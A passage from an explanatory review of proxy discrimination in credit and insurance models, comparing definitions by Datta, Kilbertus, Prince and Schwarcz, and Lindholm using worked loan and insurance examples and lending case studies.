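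The argument for treating inferred use like explicit use is also weaker here, because it relied on the fact that replacing race with a perfect proxy changes nobody's decision. A lender that switched from refusing group 1 to refusing zip code B would change its decision for one applicant in five.

Datta and colleagues tested their software on several real datasets. In the largest, the Adult data on about 48,000 people, they removed gender and trained a decision tree to predict high incomes, as a bank might to decide on loans. The tree's first test was on relationship status, which reveals most people's gender because two of its values are "husband" and "wife".

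The software can also repair a model by replacing part of the program with a constant. It selects the change that reduces accuracy the least while bringing the association or the influence below its threshold. In this case it kept the test of relationship status and replaced a test of education further down the tree, which made relationship status less influential.

A model may find another proxy after a suspect feature is deleted. In the companion paper, Datta and colleagues treated marital status as the protected attribute in the same data, removed relationship status and retrained the tree. The new tree contained a different proxy that combined being 31 or younger with sex and capital losses. Its association and influence were both about 0.1, which they describe as relatively strong. Zip code in the loan example is also a strong proxy by that standard.

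They also took a small tree that predicted drinking and inserted it at random places in a tree that predicted students' grades. The software found the inserted tree every time, and repairs reduced accuracy more when that tree had more influence.

Results from two much smaller datasets are harder to interpret. One contains the exam results of 118 firefighters from *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The whole promotion rule had an association of 0.044 with minority status, compared with 0.051 for its lieutenants' branch and 0.060 for its captains' branch. Every candidate who passed in the lieutenants' branch was non-minority, but much less could be inferred from a fail, which kept the association low. The pattern resembles masking, because each branch has a stronger association than the whole rule, but the differences are small for so few people.

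The other dataset covers 125 credit applicants in Japan. After removing gender, Datta and colleagues found an association of 0.005 for the whole tree and 0.020 for its first test, which was whether the applicant was jobless. In a sample of that size, two unrelated and evenly split features would have an association of about 0.003 on average by chance, so the whole tree's 0.005 is hardly evidence of a real association. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that the software can find proxies in decision trees, but weaker evidence that blind models often reconstruct the protected attribute.

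### Four conditions that cannot all hold

An auditor might prefer a definition that depends only on which outputs a model gives for which inputs, so that nobody has to read the program. Datta and colleagues set out four conditions that such a definition ought to satisfy:

- *Explicit use:* if T is an input and changing it alone can change the output, the model has proxy use of T.
- *Preprocessing:* if a model has proxy use of T, and one of its inputs always equals some function of the others, replacing that input with the function does not remove the proxy use.
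- *Dummy:* adding or removing an input that has no effect on the output makes no difference.
- *Independence:* if the inputs, taken together, are independent of T, the model does not have proxy use of T.

The preprocessing condition generalizes the argument about the lender that replaces the race column with a line of code. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of this kind can satisfy all four conditions, although each one sounds reasonable.

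The proof in the companion paper uses a coin toss. Let T be an applicant's group, 0 or 1, with both groups equally common. Let C be the result of a fair coin toss for each applicant, also 0 or 1. Let M = T ⊕ C, which is 1 if T and C differ and 0 if they match. Neither M nor C alone gives any information about T, but together they determine it completely.

1. Take a model that outputs M ⊕ T. Changing T changes the output, so by explicit use the model has proxy use of T.
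2. Give the model C as an extra input that it ignores. By the dummy condition, it still has proxy use.
3. Replace M with T ⊕ C, which always equals it. By preprocessing, the model still has proxy use.
4. The output is now (T ⊕ C) ⊕ T, which is just C. T no longer has any effect, so remove it. By the dummy condition, the model still has proxy use.
5. But the model now does nothing except report a coin toss, which is independent of T. By independence, it does not have proxy use.

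Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by applying versions of the four conditions to the text of the program. The text "(T ⊕ C) ⊕ T" contains T twice, and changing only one occurrence would change the output, whereas T does not appear in the text "C". The two programs can therefore get different verdicts even though they give the same output for every input. The companion paper acknowledges this drawback, stating that the theory "does not respect semantic equivalence".

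Someone who cares only about how a model treats real people could also deny that the original model's explicit use of T is objectionable. In this population, M ⊕ T equals the coin toss for every applicant, so the model never treats anyone differently because of their group.

### When one influence cancels another

Kilbertus and colleagues also accept that influences can cancel. They define a proxy as any feature that T affects, directly or through other features, and that people choose to label as a proxy. They have in mind features that correlate strongly with T and that people think should not affect the prediction. Tschantz objects that this definition leaves out features that only share a cause with T, as in the shopping-cart example.

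A model passes their test only if the proxy has no total effect on its predictions, which can require the model to *use* the proxy. Their example has three linear equations. With T for the protected attribute, P for the proxy and X for another feature that P affects, they are

P = α_P T + N_P,  X = α_X T + βP + N_X,  Ŷ = λ_P P + λ_X X,

where N_P and N_X are independent noise. Setting P to p for everyone gives

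Ŷ = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X(α_X T + N_X).

The value p drops out if λ_P = −λ_X β, and the prediction is then λ_X(X − βP).

Suppose that living in zip code B lowers people's credit scores by 20 points because there are few banks nearby. A lender that looks only at the credit score penalises residents of B by 20 points for where they live. A lender that also knows the zip code can add the 20 points back. Kilbertus and colleagues would find proxy discrimination in the model that leaves out zip code, but not in the one that uses it to add the points back. With a low enough threshold, Datta and colleagues would count the added points as proxy use, because they influence the result and depend on a feature that tracks group membership. A sensible reviewer would presumably approve them, so the two approaches differ less in practice than in definition.

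The correction is easy to get wrong. Suppose members of group 1 also have scores 30 points lower for reasons unrelated to zip code. Group 1 makes up 80% of the residents of B and 20% of those of A, so the average score in B is 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 38 points lower. A lender that added back all 38 points, rather than the 20 caused by living in B, would overcompensate by 18 and make living in B an advantage. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against treating a difference between residents as if it were the effect of living there.

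Even the correct adjustment leaves the 30 points in place. A model that takes T as an input can cancel them too, by giving T a weight of −λ_X α_X. Kilbertus and colleagues derive this weight for a related standard, under which T may affect the prediction only through features that people accept as legitimate. If the model has no access to T, the obvious solution in their example is to drop X, which also discards the legitimate information in X. Using T explicitly can therefore be part of the remedy under this standard.

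### Applicants who do not exist

Some writers on explanation use a simpler test and call a decision biased if changing only the protected attribute would change it. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), Darwiche and Hirth state this test in terms of *sufficient reasons* (the abductive explanations described earlier). A decision is biased if every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) adds that if only some do, the decision is not biased, but the model is certain to make a biased decision in some other case.

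Changing only the protected attribute may produce an applicant who cannot exist. Sonna and Grastien use this fact to prove their theorem that two rules can agree about every real applicant although only one of them depends on gender. The proof starts with any rule that ignores gender, such as approving everyone, and a real applicant whose gender follows from his other features, like the single man borrowing for a car. Changing only his gender produces a woman who cannot exist, given what the lender knows. The lender can add an exception that refuses her without changing the decision for any real applicant. The new rule then fails the test of changing only the protected attribute, which the old rule passes.

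The proof is sound, but it requires only that marital status and loan purpose reveal gender, not that either rule relies on them. A lender that approves everyone has not discriminated by proxy, even if it adds an exception for someone who doesn't exist. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust the test, not evidence that both rules discriminate. The proof also works only if some combination of group and other data never occurs. In the invented loan population, people from both groups live in both zip codes, so every combination of group and zip code occurs and the construction fails.

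The influence score that Datta and colleagues use has a similar weakness. It combines one person's data with another person's intermediate result, so it can pair the single man's application with a woman's gender and count the refusal of an applicant who doesn't exist. The effect on the score would usually be tiny.

Sonna and Grastien's own definition of proxy discrimination requires an association in only one direction. The explanation of Yahya's good credit rating meets this definition because everyone it fits is a man, although most men don't fit it. The explanation's association with gender would probably be low on the two-way measure. They also conclude that the decision about Yahya was fair, because the model gives the same rating to women who match him on age, savings and loan duration but are not single.

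### Should the verdict depend on how the program is written?

If two programs give the same output for every possible input, each person gets the same result from both, so it is hard to see how one could discriminate and the other not. Suppose a lender's code adds 4 points for belonging to group 1 and subtracts them on the next line. This harms nobody, but an auditor who reads the code would find explicit use of the protected attribute.

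Rewriting a program can also hide proxy use. The masked loan tree tests whether the zip code is in the set {w₁, w₂}. A programmer could instead test for w₁ and, if that fails, for w₂, approving interested applicants if either test succeeds and uninterested ones if both fail. The decisions are the same, but no single calculation now separates the white zip codes from the black ones. If all four zip codes are equally common, the strongest association with race left in the program is the zip code's own, at 0.5, and its influence is also 0.5. The zip code has the same two scores in the harmless tree, so an auditor who relied on the highest scores could not tell the trees apart.

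Datta and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately evade their method, and they assume companies cooperate. But a learning algorithm that tests one zip code at a time could produce the rewritten tree without anyone intending it.

*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) removes part of the problem for models that add up weighted features. An auditor can take any fraction of each term in the sum, from none to all, and treat the total as a possible proxy, so the order in which a programmer adds the terms makes no difference. The paper measures a proxy's association with the protected attribute by their squared correlation, which would be 0.36 for zip code and group in the loan population. It measures the proxy's influence on the prediction by dividing the variance of the proxy by the variance of the prediction.

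They applied the method to a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables, none of which measured race directly. One proxy within the model combined 58 of the variables and had an association of 0.85 with the racial make-up of a community. The strongest association for any single variable was 0.73.

It is less clear that the model *worked out* race. The auditor's software chose the 58 variables and the fractions, while the model only adds 90 terms. Another proxy in the same model had an association of 0.40 and varied 14.5 times as much as the final prediction, because the remaining terms cancelled most of its variation. It seems strained to say that a model acts on a quantity that its other terms mostly cancel.

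A better response to the objection is to use the program's code as a clue and base the verdict on how the model treats people. The masked bank can be exposed without reading its code, because it approves every interested white applicant and no interested black one. The hard part is knowing to look at interested applicants separately, which a reader can learn from the code. The lender that adds 4 points and then removes them would raise the same suspicion, but no comparison of applicants would confirm it. On this approach, working out race and acting on it still counts as using race, but the way a harmless program is written doesn't count against it.

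This approach still requires a program whose intermediate calculations people can identify. The software that Datta and colleagues built handles decision trees, random forests, rule lists and linear models. They expect deep learning to need new methods, because a neural network written out in the same form would be too large to be practical. Finding out whether a language model acts on the sex it recognises in a résumé therefore requires a different kind of evidence.

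## What happens to a proxy when the protected attribute is added to the model?

Zip code usually carries less weight in a lender's model once the model also has the applicant's race. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) attributes this to omitted-variable bias. When a model leaves out a variable that helps predict the outcome, the weights on features correlated with that variable reflect part of its predictive power as well as their own.

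Suppose the outcome is a + bP + cT plus random noise. If a lender fits a model on P alone, the weight on P comes out as

b + cδ,

where δ is the weight P would get in a model that predicts T from P. The extra term cδ is zero if T has no bearing on the outcome (c = 0) or if P reveals nothing about T (δ = 0). In the invented loan population, living in zip code B adds b = 0.04 to the risk of default and belonging to group 1 adds c = 0.06. Group 1 makes up 80% of the residents of B and 20% of those of A, so δ = 0.6. A blind model therefore gives zip code a weight of 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.076. Of this, 0.04 is the zip code's own effect and 0.036 comes from group membership. The rest of this section calls the 0.036 *borrowed* weight.

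The same thing happens in models that do more than add up weighted features. Take everyone with the same value p of P, and split them by T. The average outcome for all of them is the average of the subgroups' averages, with each subgroup weighted by its size:

E[Y | P = p] = Σₜ E[Y | P = p, T = t] × Pr(T = t | P = p).

The left-hand side is a well-fitted blind model's prediction. On the right, the first factor is an aware model's prediction for each group, and the second is the probability of belonging to that group given the zip code. In zip code A, the aware model predicts 0.08 for group 0 and 0.14 for group 1, so the blind model predicts 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.092. In zip code B, the aware model predicts 0.12 and 0.18, so the blind model predicts 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.168. The blind model's predictions for the two zip codes again differ by 0.076.

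In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) use made-up data for a health insurer that is not allowed to use gender. Smokers make 0.229 claims per unit of cover and non-smokers 0.176, so smoking seems to add 0.053. But 85% of the smokers are women, compared with 30% of the non-smokers, and women claim more often than men. Smoking adds only 0.027 among women and 0.007 among men, so most of its apparent effect is due to gender.

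Lindholm and colleagues describe blind prices as resting on an implicit inference of the protected attribute. This description can suggest more than the formula establishes, because the formula holds for any characteristic substituted for T, including an applicant's star sign. A blind lender's whole model may consist of the numbers 0.092 and 0.168, with no separate step that infers anyone's group. The borrowed weight is still real, and it would disappear if the two groups defaulted equally often within each zip code.

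### Three models of the same borrowers

A lender that has data on T can also build an *averaged* model. The lender first fits the aware model, then gives every applicant in a zip code the average of the two groups' predictions for that zip code, weighted by each group's share of the whole population. Here the groups are equal in size, so the prediction is (0.08 + 0.14)/2 = 0.11 in A and (0.12 + 0.18)/2 = 0.15 in B.

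| Applicants | Share of population | Aware | Blind | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 in A | 40% | 0.08 | 0.092 | 0.11 |
| Group 0 in B | 10% | 0.12 | 0.168 | 0.15 |
| Group 1 in A | 10% | 0.14 | 0.092 | 0.11 |
| Group 1 in B | 40% | 0.18 | 0.168 | 0.15 |
| Average for group 0 | | 0.088 | 0.1072 | 0.118 |
| Average for group 1 | | 0.172 | 0.1528 | 0.142 |
| Gap between the groups | | 0.084 | 0.0456 | 0.024 |

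The aware model's predictions match the true risks, and the gap between the groups is 0.084. Group membership itself accounts for 0.06 of this. The other 0.024 arises because living in B adds 0.04 to the risk, and the share of people living there is 60 percentage points higher in group 1.

Deleting T removes its effect of 0.06, but 0.0216 of that returns through the extra weight the model then puts on zip code (0.6 × 0.036). This is 36% of the effect, which equals the squared correlation between zip code and group. With more features, the lender could predict group membership better, and more of the effect would return.

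The averaged model removes both the 0.06 and the part that returns. It leaves the 0.024 difference, because people in B default more often whichever group they belong to. Someone might object to that difference too, for instance because housing discrimination put group 1 in B, but averaging over T does not remove it.

Switching from the blind model to the averaged one lowers the predicted risk for everyone in B and raises it for everyone in A. The fifth of group 1 who live in A therefore end up worse off, and the fifth of group 0 who live in B end up better off. The averaged model is also less accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.030, compared with 0.024 for the blind model. If the lender ignored zip code and predicted 0.13 for everyone, the error would be 0.045.

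### Does the feature still predict once the model has T?

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, base their definition of proxy discrimination on this kind of comparison. For them, a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group qualifies if its usefulness to the decision-maker derives "at least in part" from that disparate impact. This can happen because the decision-maker wants to harm the group. It can also happen without that intent, when group membership helps predict something legitimate, such as insurance claims, and no permitted data capture that information more directly.

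They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a certain Facebook group. The group campaigns to give African Americans more access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Its members are relatively likely to have a family connection to these cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic information, because it would probably stop predicting claims if the model also had data on applicants' genetic predispositions.

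Prince and Schwarcz argue that membership is probably not a proxy for race, even if African Americans pay more as a result of its use, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race. They assume that variables like income and access to healthcare explain any racial differences in life expectancy. The argument works only if the insurer's model includes those variables. Otherwise, race would carry information about income and membership would carry information about race, so controlling for race would reduce membership's predictive power.

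This standard also sensibly implies that the result of the genetic test for sickle cell is not a proxy for race. Once a model has that result, race adds little or nothing to the prediction, so the weight on the result stays the same when race is added.

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) argues that the definition misses a case that plausibly involves a proxy. A bank trains an algorithm on data without racial labels. The algorithm uses zip code to predict repayment, and as a result the bank disproportionately refuses loans to Black and Latino borrowers. Hellman calls this unintentional redlining. Zip code would still predict repayment in a model that controlled for race, because it also correlates with wealth and income. So zip code is not a proxy for race under the definition as Hellman reads it.

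Hellman takes Prince and Schwarcz to require that a proxy predict the outcome *only* through its correlation with race. Prince and Schwarcz's own wording, "at least in part", is weaker, and the Facebook group is an extreme case in which all the predictive power disappears. In the loan example, zip code keeps a weight of 0.04 when T is added to the model, so it is not a proxy on the strict reading. It is one on the weaker reading, because 0.036 of its original 0.076, or just under half, came from its correlation with T. Prince and Schwarcz also write that a firm can clear a feature by showing that it stays "similarly predictive" when the model controls for group membership, and a fall from 0.076 to 0.04 would hardly qualify.

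Most of the objection therefore depends on the strict reading, but part of it does not. Suppose that group membership had no effect of its own on default, so that everyone in A had a risk of 0.08 and everyone in B a risk of 0.12. Adding T to the model would then change nothing. Group 1 would still have a higher average risk score, 0.112 against 0.088, and a bank that relied on zip code would still turn away more of its members. On either reading, this is ordinary disparate impact and not proxy discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz make this distinction deliberately, but someone who thinks zip code is a proxy for race because of segregation will disagree with it.

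The weaker reading also has a drawback, because "at least in part" makes a great many features count as proxies. Almost any feature that correlates with T will have some borrowed weight whenever T helps to predict the outcome. It seems better to report how much of a feature's weight is borrowed than only whether any of it is.

One of the remedies that Prince and Schwarcz propose fits badly with their own definition. They suggest requiring firms to offer a plausible causal story for the features their models rely on most, arguing that a feature with a causal link to the outcome "cannot be acting as a proxy". But Lindholm and colleagues point out that diabetes raises health costs directly and can also act as a proxy for race where some ethnic groups are more prone to it. Similarly, if living in B makes people more likely to default because there are few jobs nearby, zip code is a cause of default,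 but a blind model still gives it a weight of 0.076 when the causal story can justify only 0.04.

More data can increase or reduce borrowing. Prince and Schwarcz expect it to increase where the protected attribute contains information that no permitted data capture directly, as genetic test results do, because a larger dataset offers more ways to reconstruct the attribute. They expect it to decrease where the attribute predicts the outcome only because it tracks something measurable, such as a college degree, since a firm that can obtain degree records has less use for a stand-in. In the formula, new data can raise δ, the accuracy with which features reveal T, or reduce c, what T adds to the prediction.

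### Comparing the weights with and without T

An auditor who has data on T can fit the model twice, once with T and once without, and compare the weight on P. If the two weights are close, the model uses P for reasons other than its link with T. If the weight falls when T is added, part of the original weight came from that link. In the loan example, it falls from 0.076 to 0.04. Tschantz traces this approach back at least to a US Federal Trade Commission report on the credit scores that car insurers use. Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum later compared weights in this way to test whether credit scores stand in for policyholders' income, and Prince and Schwarcz cite their study as evidence that one insurer's scores do not.

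Tschantz warns that this reasoning assumes the algorithm will use T rather than P whenever T is more closely connected to the outcome. The assumption fails for ridge regression when two features predict equally well. Suppose X₁, X₂ and the outcome are always equal. With a small penalty, ridge regression gives a feature a weight of about 1 if it has only that feature. If it has both, it gives each a weight of about 0.5, because splitting the weight keeps the sum of the squared weights low.

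An auditor who suspects X₁ will see its weight fall by half when X₂ is added to the model, and conclude that X₁ is a proxy for X₂. An auditor who suspects X₂ will instead conclude that X₂ is a proxy for X₁. They can't tell from the weights alone which of them is right, so they need to know something about the subject.

Lasso regression is worse because it penalises the absolute size of the weights, so splits of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0 and 1 all receive the same penalty. Small chance variations in the data can determine which feature gets the weight, and the same audit might produce a different result on a new sample.

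Even without a penalty, the data may not be enough to separate the effect of zip code from that of group membership. Suppose group 1 lived only in B, with a default risk of 0.18, and group 0 only in A, with a risk of 0.08. The difference of 0.10 could come from either variable or any mixture of the two, and no way of fitting the model could determine which. Zip code would then be a perfect proxy in the sense that Datta and colleagues use, but comparing the weights could not identify it as one.

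Borrowed weight can also be negative. If belonging to group 1 lowered the risk of default by 0.06, zip code's weight in the blind model would be 0.04 − 0.036 = 0.004, and adding T would raise it to 0.04. An auditor who looked only for falling weights would miss this, although zip code would contain just as much information about group membership as before.

Tschantz describes another approach, training the algorithm on some datasets where P reveals T and others where it doesn't, to see whether it still uses P. The result depends on how the auditor breaks the link between P and T. The auditor could reweight the loan records so that both groups are equally common in each zip code, without changing the default rates. A blind model trained on the new data would predict 0.11 in A and 0.15 in B, just like the averaged model, so 0.04 of the weight doesn't depend on the link. The auditor could instead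 shuffle the zip codes at random among the borrowers, but that would also break the link between zip code and default, reducing the weight to zero and making zip code look like nothing but a proxy. Tschantz sees no obvious standard method.

### Fitting with T and then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor proposed the averaged model as a remedy. The model-builder first fits the model with the protected attribute included, so that the other features keep only the predictive power they have apart from it. To make predictions, the model-builder then replaces each person's value of the attribute with the population average.

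In the loan example, deleting the term for T after fitting would make the predictions too low on average. They would be 0.08 in A and 0.12 in B, with an average of 0.10, although 13% of borrowers default. Keeping the term and giving everyone the average value of T, 0.5, adds 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 to each prediction and produces the correct average.

Pope and Sydnor tried the method on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which American states use to identify unemployed people who are likely to use up their benefits and refer them to job-search help. They conclude that the method can eliminate proxy effects while keeping accuracy that would be lost by banning the contentious features. Similarly, in the loan example, the averaged model has a typical error of 0.030, compared with 0.045 for a model without zip code.

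Lindholm and colleagues describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as "essentially the same" as their own *discrimination-free price*, for which they supply a justification in terms of probability. Their formula is

h(p) = Σₜ E[Y | P = p, T = t] × Pr*(T = t).

This formula differs from the blind model's only in that the weight on each group no longer depends on p, so a person's zip code cannot affect their price by revealing their group. The weights Pr* are usually the groups' shares of all customers. In the smoking example, the formula gives prices of 0.200 for smokers and 0.184 for non-smokers, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.053 to 0.016.

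The price also has a causal interpretation in some cases. If group membership is the only thing that influences both where people live and whether they default, then 0.15 is the default rate if everyone moved to B. That condition can easily fail, as in Hellman's example, where wealth also influences both. The remaining 0.04 would then include weight that zip code gets from its correlation with wealth, because averaging over T removes only the weight it gets from its correlation with T.

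An insurer that charges discrimination-free prices may collect too little or too much money overall. In the smoking example, the prices would cover about 110.8 of the 112 claims. They fall short because smoking raises women's claim rate more than men's and most smokers are women, an overlap the formula doesn't account for. Lindholm and colleagues treat this as an important side effect and propose corrections. One is to change the weights. Counting women as 48.3% of customers instead of their actual 44.8% would make the prices cover all the claims. The problem doesn't arise in the loan example, where the effects of zip code and group add together.

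Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, found a more serious limitation when they studied the use of consumer data to choose restaurants for food-safety inspections. Such data can disproportionately harm Asian establishments, and Pope and Sydnor's method may not fix this if the groups have very different features. The method needs a prediction for every combination of features and group, so the model has to extrapolate to combinations that rarely occur. If almost nobody in group 1 lived in A, for example, the 0.14 that goes into A's averaged prediction would be little more than a guess. Common machine-learning techniques make this problem worse.

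### Getting the data on T

The remedy requires data on the protected attribute, which many firms do not have. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network that needs this data for only some customers. The network takes the permitted features as inputs and produces one price for each possible value of the attribute, and the insurer then averages these prices. During training, the network also learns to predict the attribute for customers whose records lack it. In tests on synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when the records were complete, and far more accurate when many records lacked the attribute.

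The insurer trains the network to infer a customer's missing gender in order to stop gender from affecting the price, and the network's inferences do not determine the weights in the final average. This complicates the idea that inferring the protected attribute is a way of using it against people. A rule against inferring the attribute at any stage would forbid this remedy as well as harmful uses of inference.

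In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026), the insurer never sees the protected attribute. A trusted third party holds a version of it with random errors added to protect customers' privacy. The insurer sends its other data to the third party, which estimates a separate pricing model for each group and averages the results. Zhang and colleagues provide methods both for when the third party knows how common the errors are and for when it doesn't.

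Errors in T matter a great deal if nobody corrects for them. Suppose a random 20% of the group labels in the loan data were wrong, and the lender fitted and averaged the model as if they were right. Zip code would still contain information about a borrower's true group that the faulty label did not, so the averaged predictions would differ by about 0.066 between the zip codes. Nearly three-quarters of the borrowed weight would remain. A lender that knew the error rate could correct for the errors. In A, 32% of the labels would be "group 1", from which the lender could work out that the true share is 20%. It could then calculate how many people with each label truly belong to each group, and recover the correct risks of 0.08 and 0.14.

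Prince and Schwarcz call the averaging method promising but list several risks. A firm that learns how well a protected attribute predicts its costs may be tempted to discriminate on purpose. Measuring people by race or health status may be demeaning in itself, and regulators may lack the expertise to check that a firm did the calculation honestly. It is unclear whether the law always permits a firm to fit a model with T to neutralise it.

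### Why a price without proxy effects can fail fairness tests

Computer scientists often judge a model by comparing its results across groups. *Statistical parity* requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. *Equalized odds* requires this only among people with the same actual outcome. *Predictive parity* requires outcomes to have the same distribution in every group among people who get the same prediction.

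The averaged loan model fails all of these fairness criteria. The groups' average predictions differ by 0.024, and they also differ among borrowers who default, since those in group 1 are more likely to live in B. Among people with a predicted risk of 0.15, 18% of those in group 1 default, compared with 12% of those in group 0. The aware model satisfies predictive parity exactly, but it has the widest gap between the groups.

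T affects default in this population, but that does not explain these failures. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which T makes no difference to claims once the insurer has the permitted features. The two permitted features, X₁ and X₂, are unrelated to each other but have correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 with T, respectively. All the variables follow normal distributions. A customer's expected claim equals X₁, while X₂ affects only how widely claims vary around that figure. The blind, aware and averaged prices therefore all equal X₁, and there is no proxy effect to remove.

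This price still fails every test. It violates statistical parity because X₁ correlates with T. It violates equalized odds because customers with the same claims can have different values of X₁, which still carry information about T. It violates predictive parity because, among customers who pay the same price, the spread of claims depends on X₂ and so varies with T, even though expected claims are the same for every group.

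The last failure is less worrying than it sounds, because an insurance price is meant to cover expected claims and the example satisfies a weaker version of predictive parity that compares only averages. Lindholm and colleagues suggest looking for weaker versions of the tests.

Lindholm and colleagues note that under statistical parity, an insurer whose customers show a correlation of 0.1 between X₁ and T could not charge X₁, while a competitor whose customers show no correlation could. A price of X₁ − X₂/9 would be independent of T, because the correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 cancel, so their further claim that the first insurer would have to charge everyone the same isn't quite true. But X₂ has no bearing on a customer's expected claims, and this price depends on it only because it is correlated with the protected attribute, T. To vary its prices and still pass the test, the insurer would have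 to use X₂ as a proxy for T.

### A benchmark that needs T

If proxies are features with borrowed weight, whether a feature is a proxy depends on how its weight compares with the weight it would get in a model that includes T, even if the lender's own model does not. In the loan example, zip code gets a weight of 0.04 in a properly fitted aware model. The table compares four models with this benchmark. The last is the evasive lender's, which keeps the blind model's weight on zip code and adds a negligible term for group membership.

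| Lender's model | Does it take T as an input? | Weight on zip code | Borrowed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | 0.076 | 0.036 |
| Averaged | No | 0.04 | None |
| Aware | Yes | 0.04 | None |
| Blind model plus a negligible term for T | Yes | 0.076 | 0.036 |

Whether the model uses the protected attribute, T, does not settle whether zip code is a proxy. People who say that a proxy requires T to be absent are right about the typical case, because a model fitted without T usually gives zip code extra weight. Properly refitting the model with T removes the extra weight, but the lender can then take T out again by averaging over it, without restoring that weight.

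The benchmark has to come from a model that correctly separates the effects of P and T, and the lender's own kind of model may not do this. The aware ridge model described earlier gives P a weight of 0.25, but the correct benchmark is zero, so all of that weight is borrowed.

The comparison also depends on the other features in the model. If the lender obtained data that explained why group 1 defaults more often, such as debts that the application form doesn't ask about, T would add nothing to the prediction, and zip code would get no weight from its correlation with T. Without those data or a record of T, a lender can see that its model gives zip code a weight of 0.076, but it can't tell how much of that weight comes from the correlation.

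## What do lending cases show about withholding or supplying the protected attribute?

Countries differ on whether lenders may use an applicant's gender. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulates the effect of three legal regimes by training statistical and machine-learning models under each, using a large public dataset of non-mortgage loans from Home Credit, an international lender. Ovchinnikov describes the regimes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*. Singapore lets lenders collect gender and use it in their models. Canada and the European Union let them collect it, but not use it as a feature in the models that decide on individual loans. The United States, in Ovchinnikov's summary, forbids both.

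### Loan models without gender

The study measured discrimination by comparing men's and women's *positive predictive values*, the share of approved applicants who repay. Removing gender from the models increased this measure of discrimination nearly 2.8-fold and cut profits by about 0.25%.

Ovchinnikov explains the result with an example. Women repay more reliably than men with the same work experience, so a woman with three years of experience may be as good a risk as a man with five. A lender that knows applicants' gender approves both. A lender that doesn't know gender, and whose past borrowers were mostly men, sees that people with three years of experience tend to be poor risks and rejects the woman.

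The blind lender harms the woman, but this isn't proxy discrimination on any of the three views of proxies. Women in the example have less experience but repay more reliably, so leaving gender out makes experience look less useful than it is (negative borrowed weight). She loses because the lender no longer counts her gender in her favor, and no other feature, including experience, stands in for it.

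Whether using the protected attribute narrows the gap between groups also depends on which gap is measured. Suppose the lender in the invented loan population approves anyone with a predicted risk below 15%. With a blind model, it approves everyone in zip code A, which is 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. Of those approved, 92% of group 0 and 86% of group 1 repay, a gap of 6 percentage points. With an aware model, the lender also approves the members of group 0 who live in B. The gap in repayment narrows to 5.2 points, but the gap in approval rates grows from 60 points to 80. In the Home Credit simulation, women gained from the use of gender because they defaulted less often than their other features suggested, so a group that defaults more often than its other features suggest would lose.

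Under the Canadian and European rules, a lender can still use gender to prepare the training data. It can repeat women's records or drop some of the men's, so that the average applicant with three years of experience more closely resembles a female applicant. The model then approves women and men with that much experience alike, which reduces discrimination but lowers profit somewhat. The lender can also use gender to choose the model's general settings, such as how many variables to include, and then fit the weights without gender. According to INSEAD Knowledge, this second method reduced discrimination with only a minor loss of profit.

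A lender that operates in several countries can also train a model to guess gender using data from countries where it is allowed to collect it, then use the guesses in countries where it is not. The guesses were up to 91% accurate, and using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profits by 0.15%. This is a clear example of inferred use, and it benefits women.

It also suggests that the ordinary blind models were not already doing the same thing. Their features could predict gender with high accuracy, but if the models had fully used that information, the guesses would have added little.

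Real loan prices show a similar pattern. *Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) examined 9,707 consumer loans from a Lithuanian peer-to-peer platform. Men's odds of default were about 37% higher than those of women with the same credit rating, age, education and loan amount, but the study found no significant difference in the interest rates they paid. If the platform had inferred gender from other data and used it to set rates, men should have paid more. The study infers that women were effectively subsidising men, though it doesn't estimate by how much. It covers only one platform and lacks data on borrowers' households, which might explain part of the difference in defaults.

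Coots, Bartlett and colleagues propose measuring discrimination in loan pricing by profit. A lender overcharges a group, on this measure, if it earns more from that group's loans. This can reverse the verdict on a blind lender. In the loan example, the blind model understates the risk of everyone in group 1 and overstates the risk of everyone in group 0. If interest rates follow the predictions, the lender earns more from group 0 and so discriminates against that group. But while members of group 1 in B pay less than they would under a model that uses T, they pay more than they would under one that averages T out. The blind model gives them a predicted risk of 0.168 instead of the averaged model's 0.15 because their zip code is associated with their group.

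### Does machine learning reconstruct race?

A more powerful model might be better at working out race from other data, and it might also simply be better at predicting default. In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possibilities by predicting defaults on US mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. Their traditional model was logistic regression, which combines the features in a weighted sum and converts the result into a probability.

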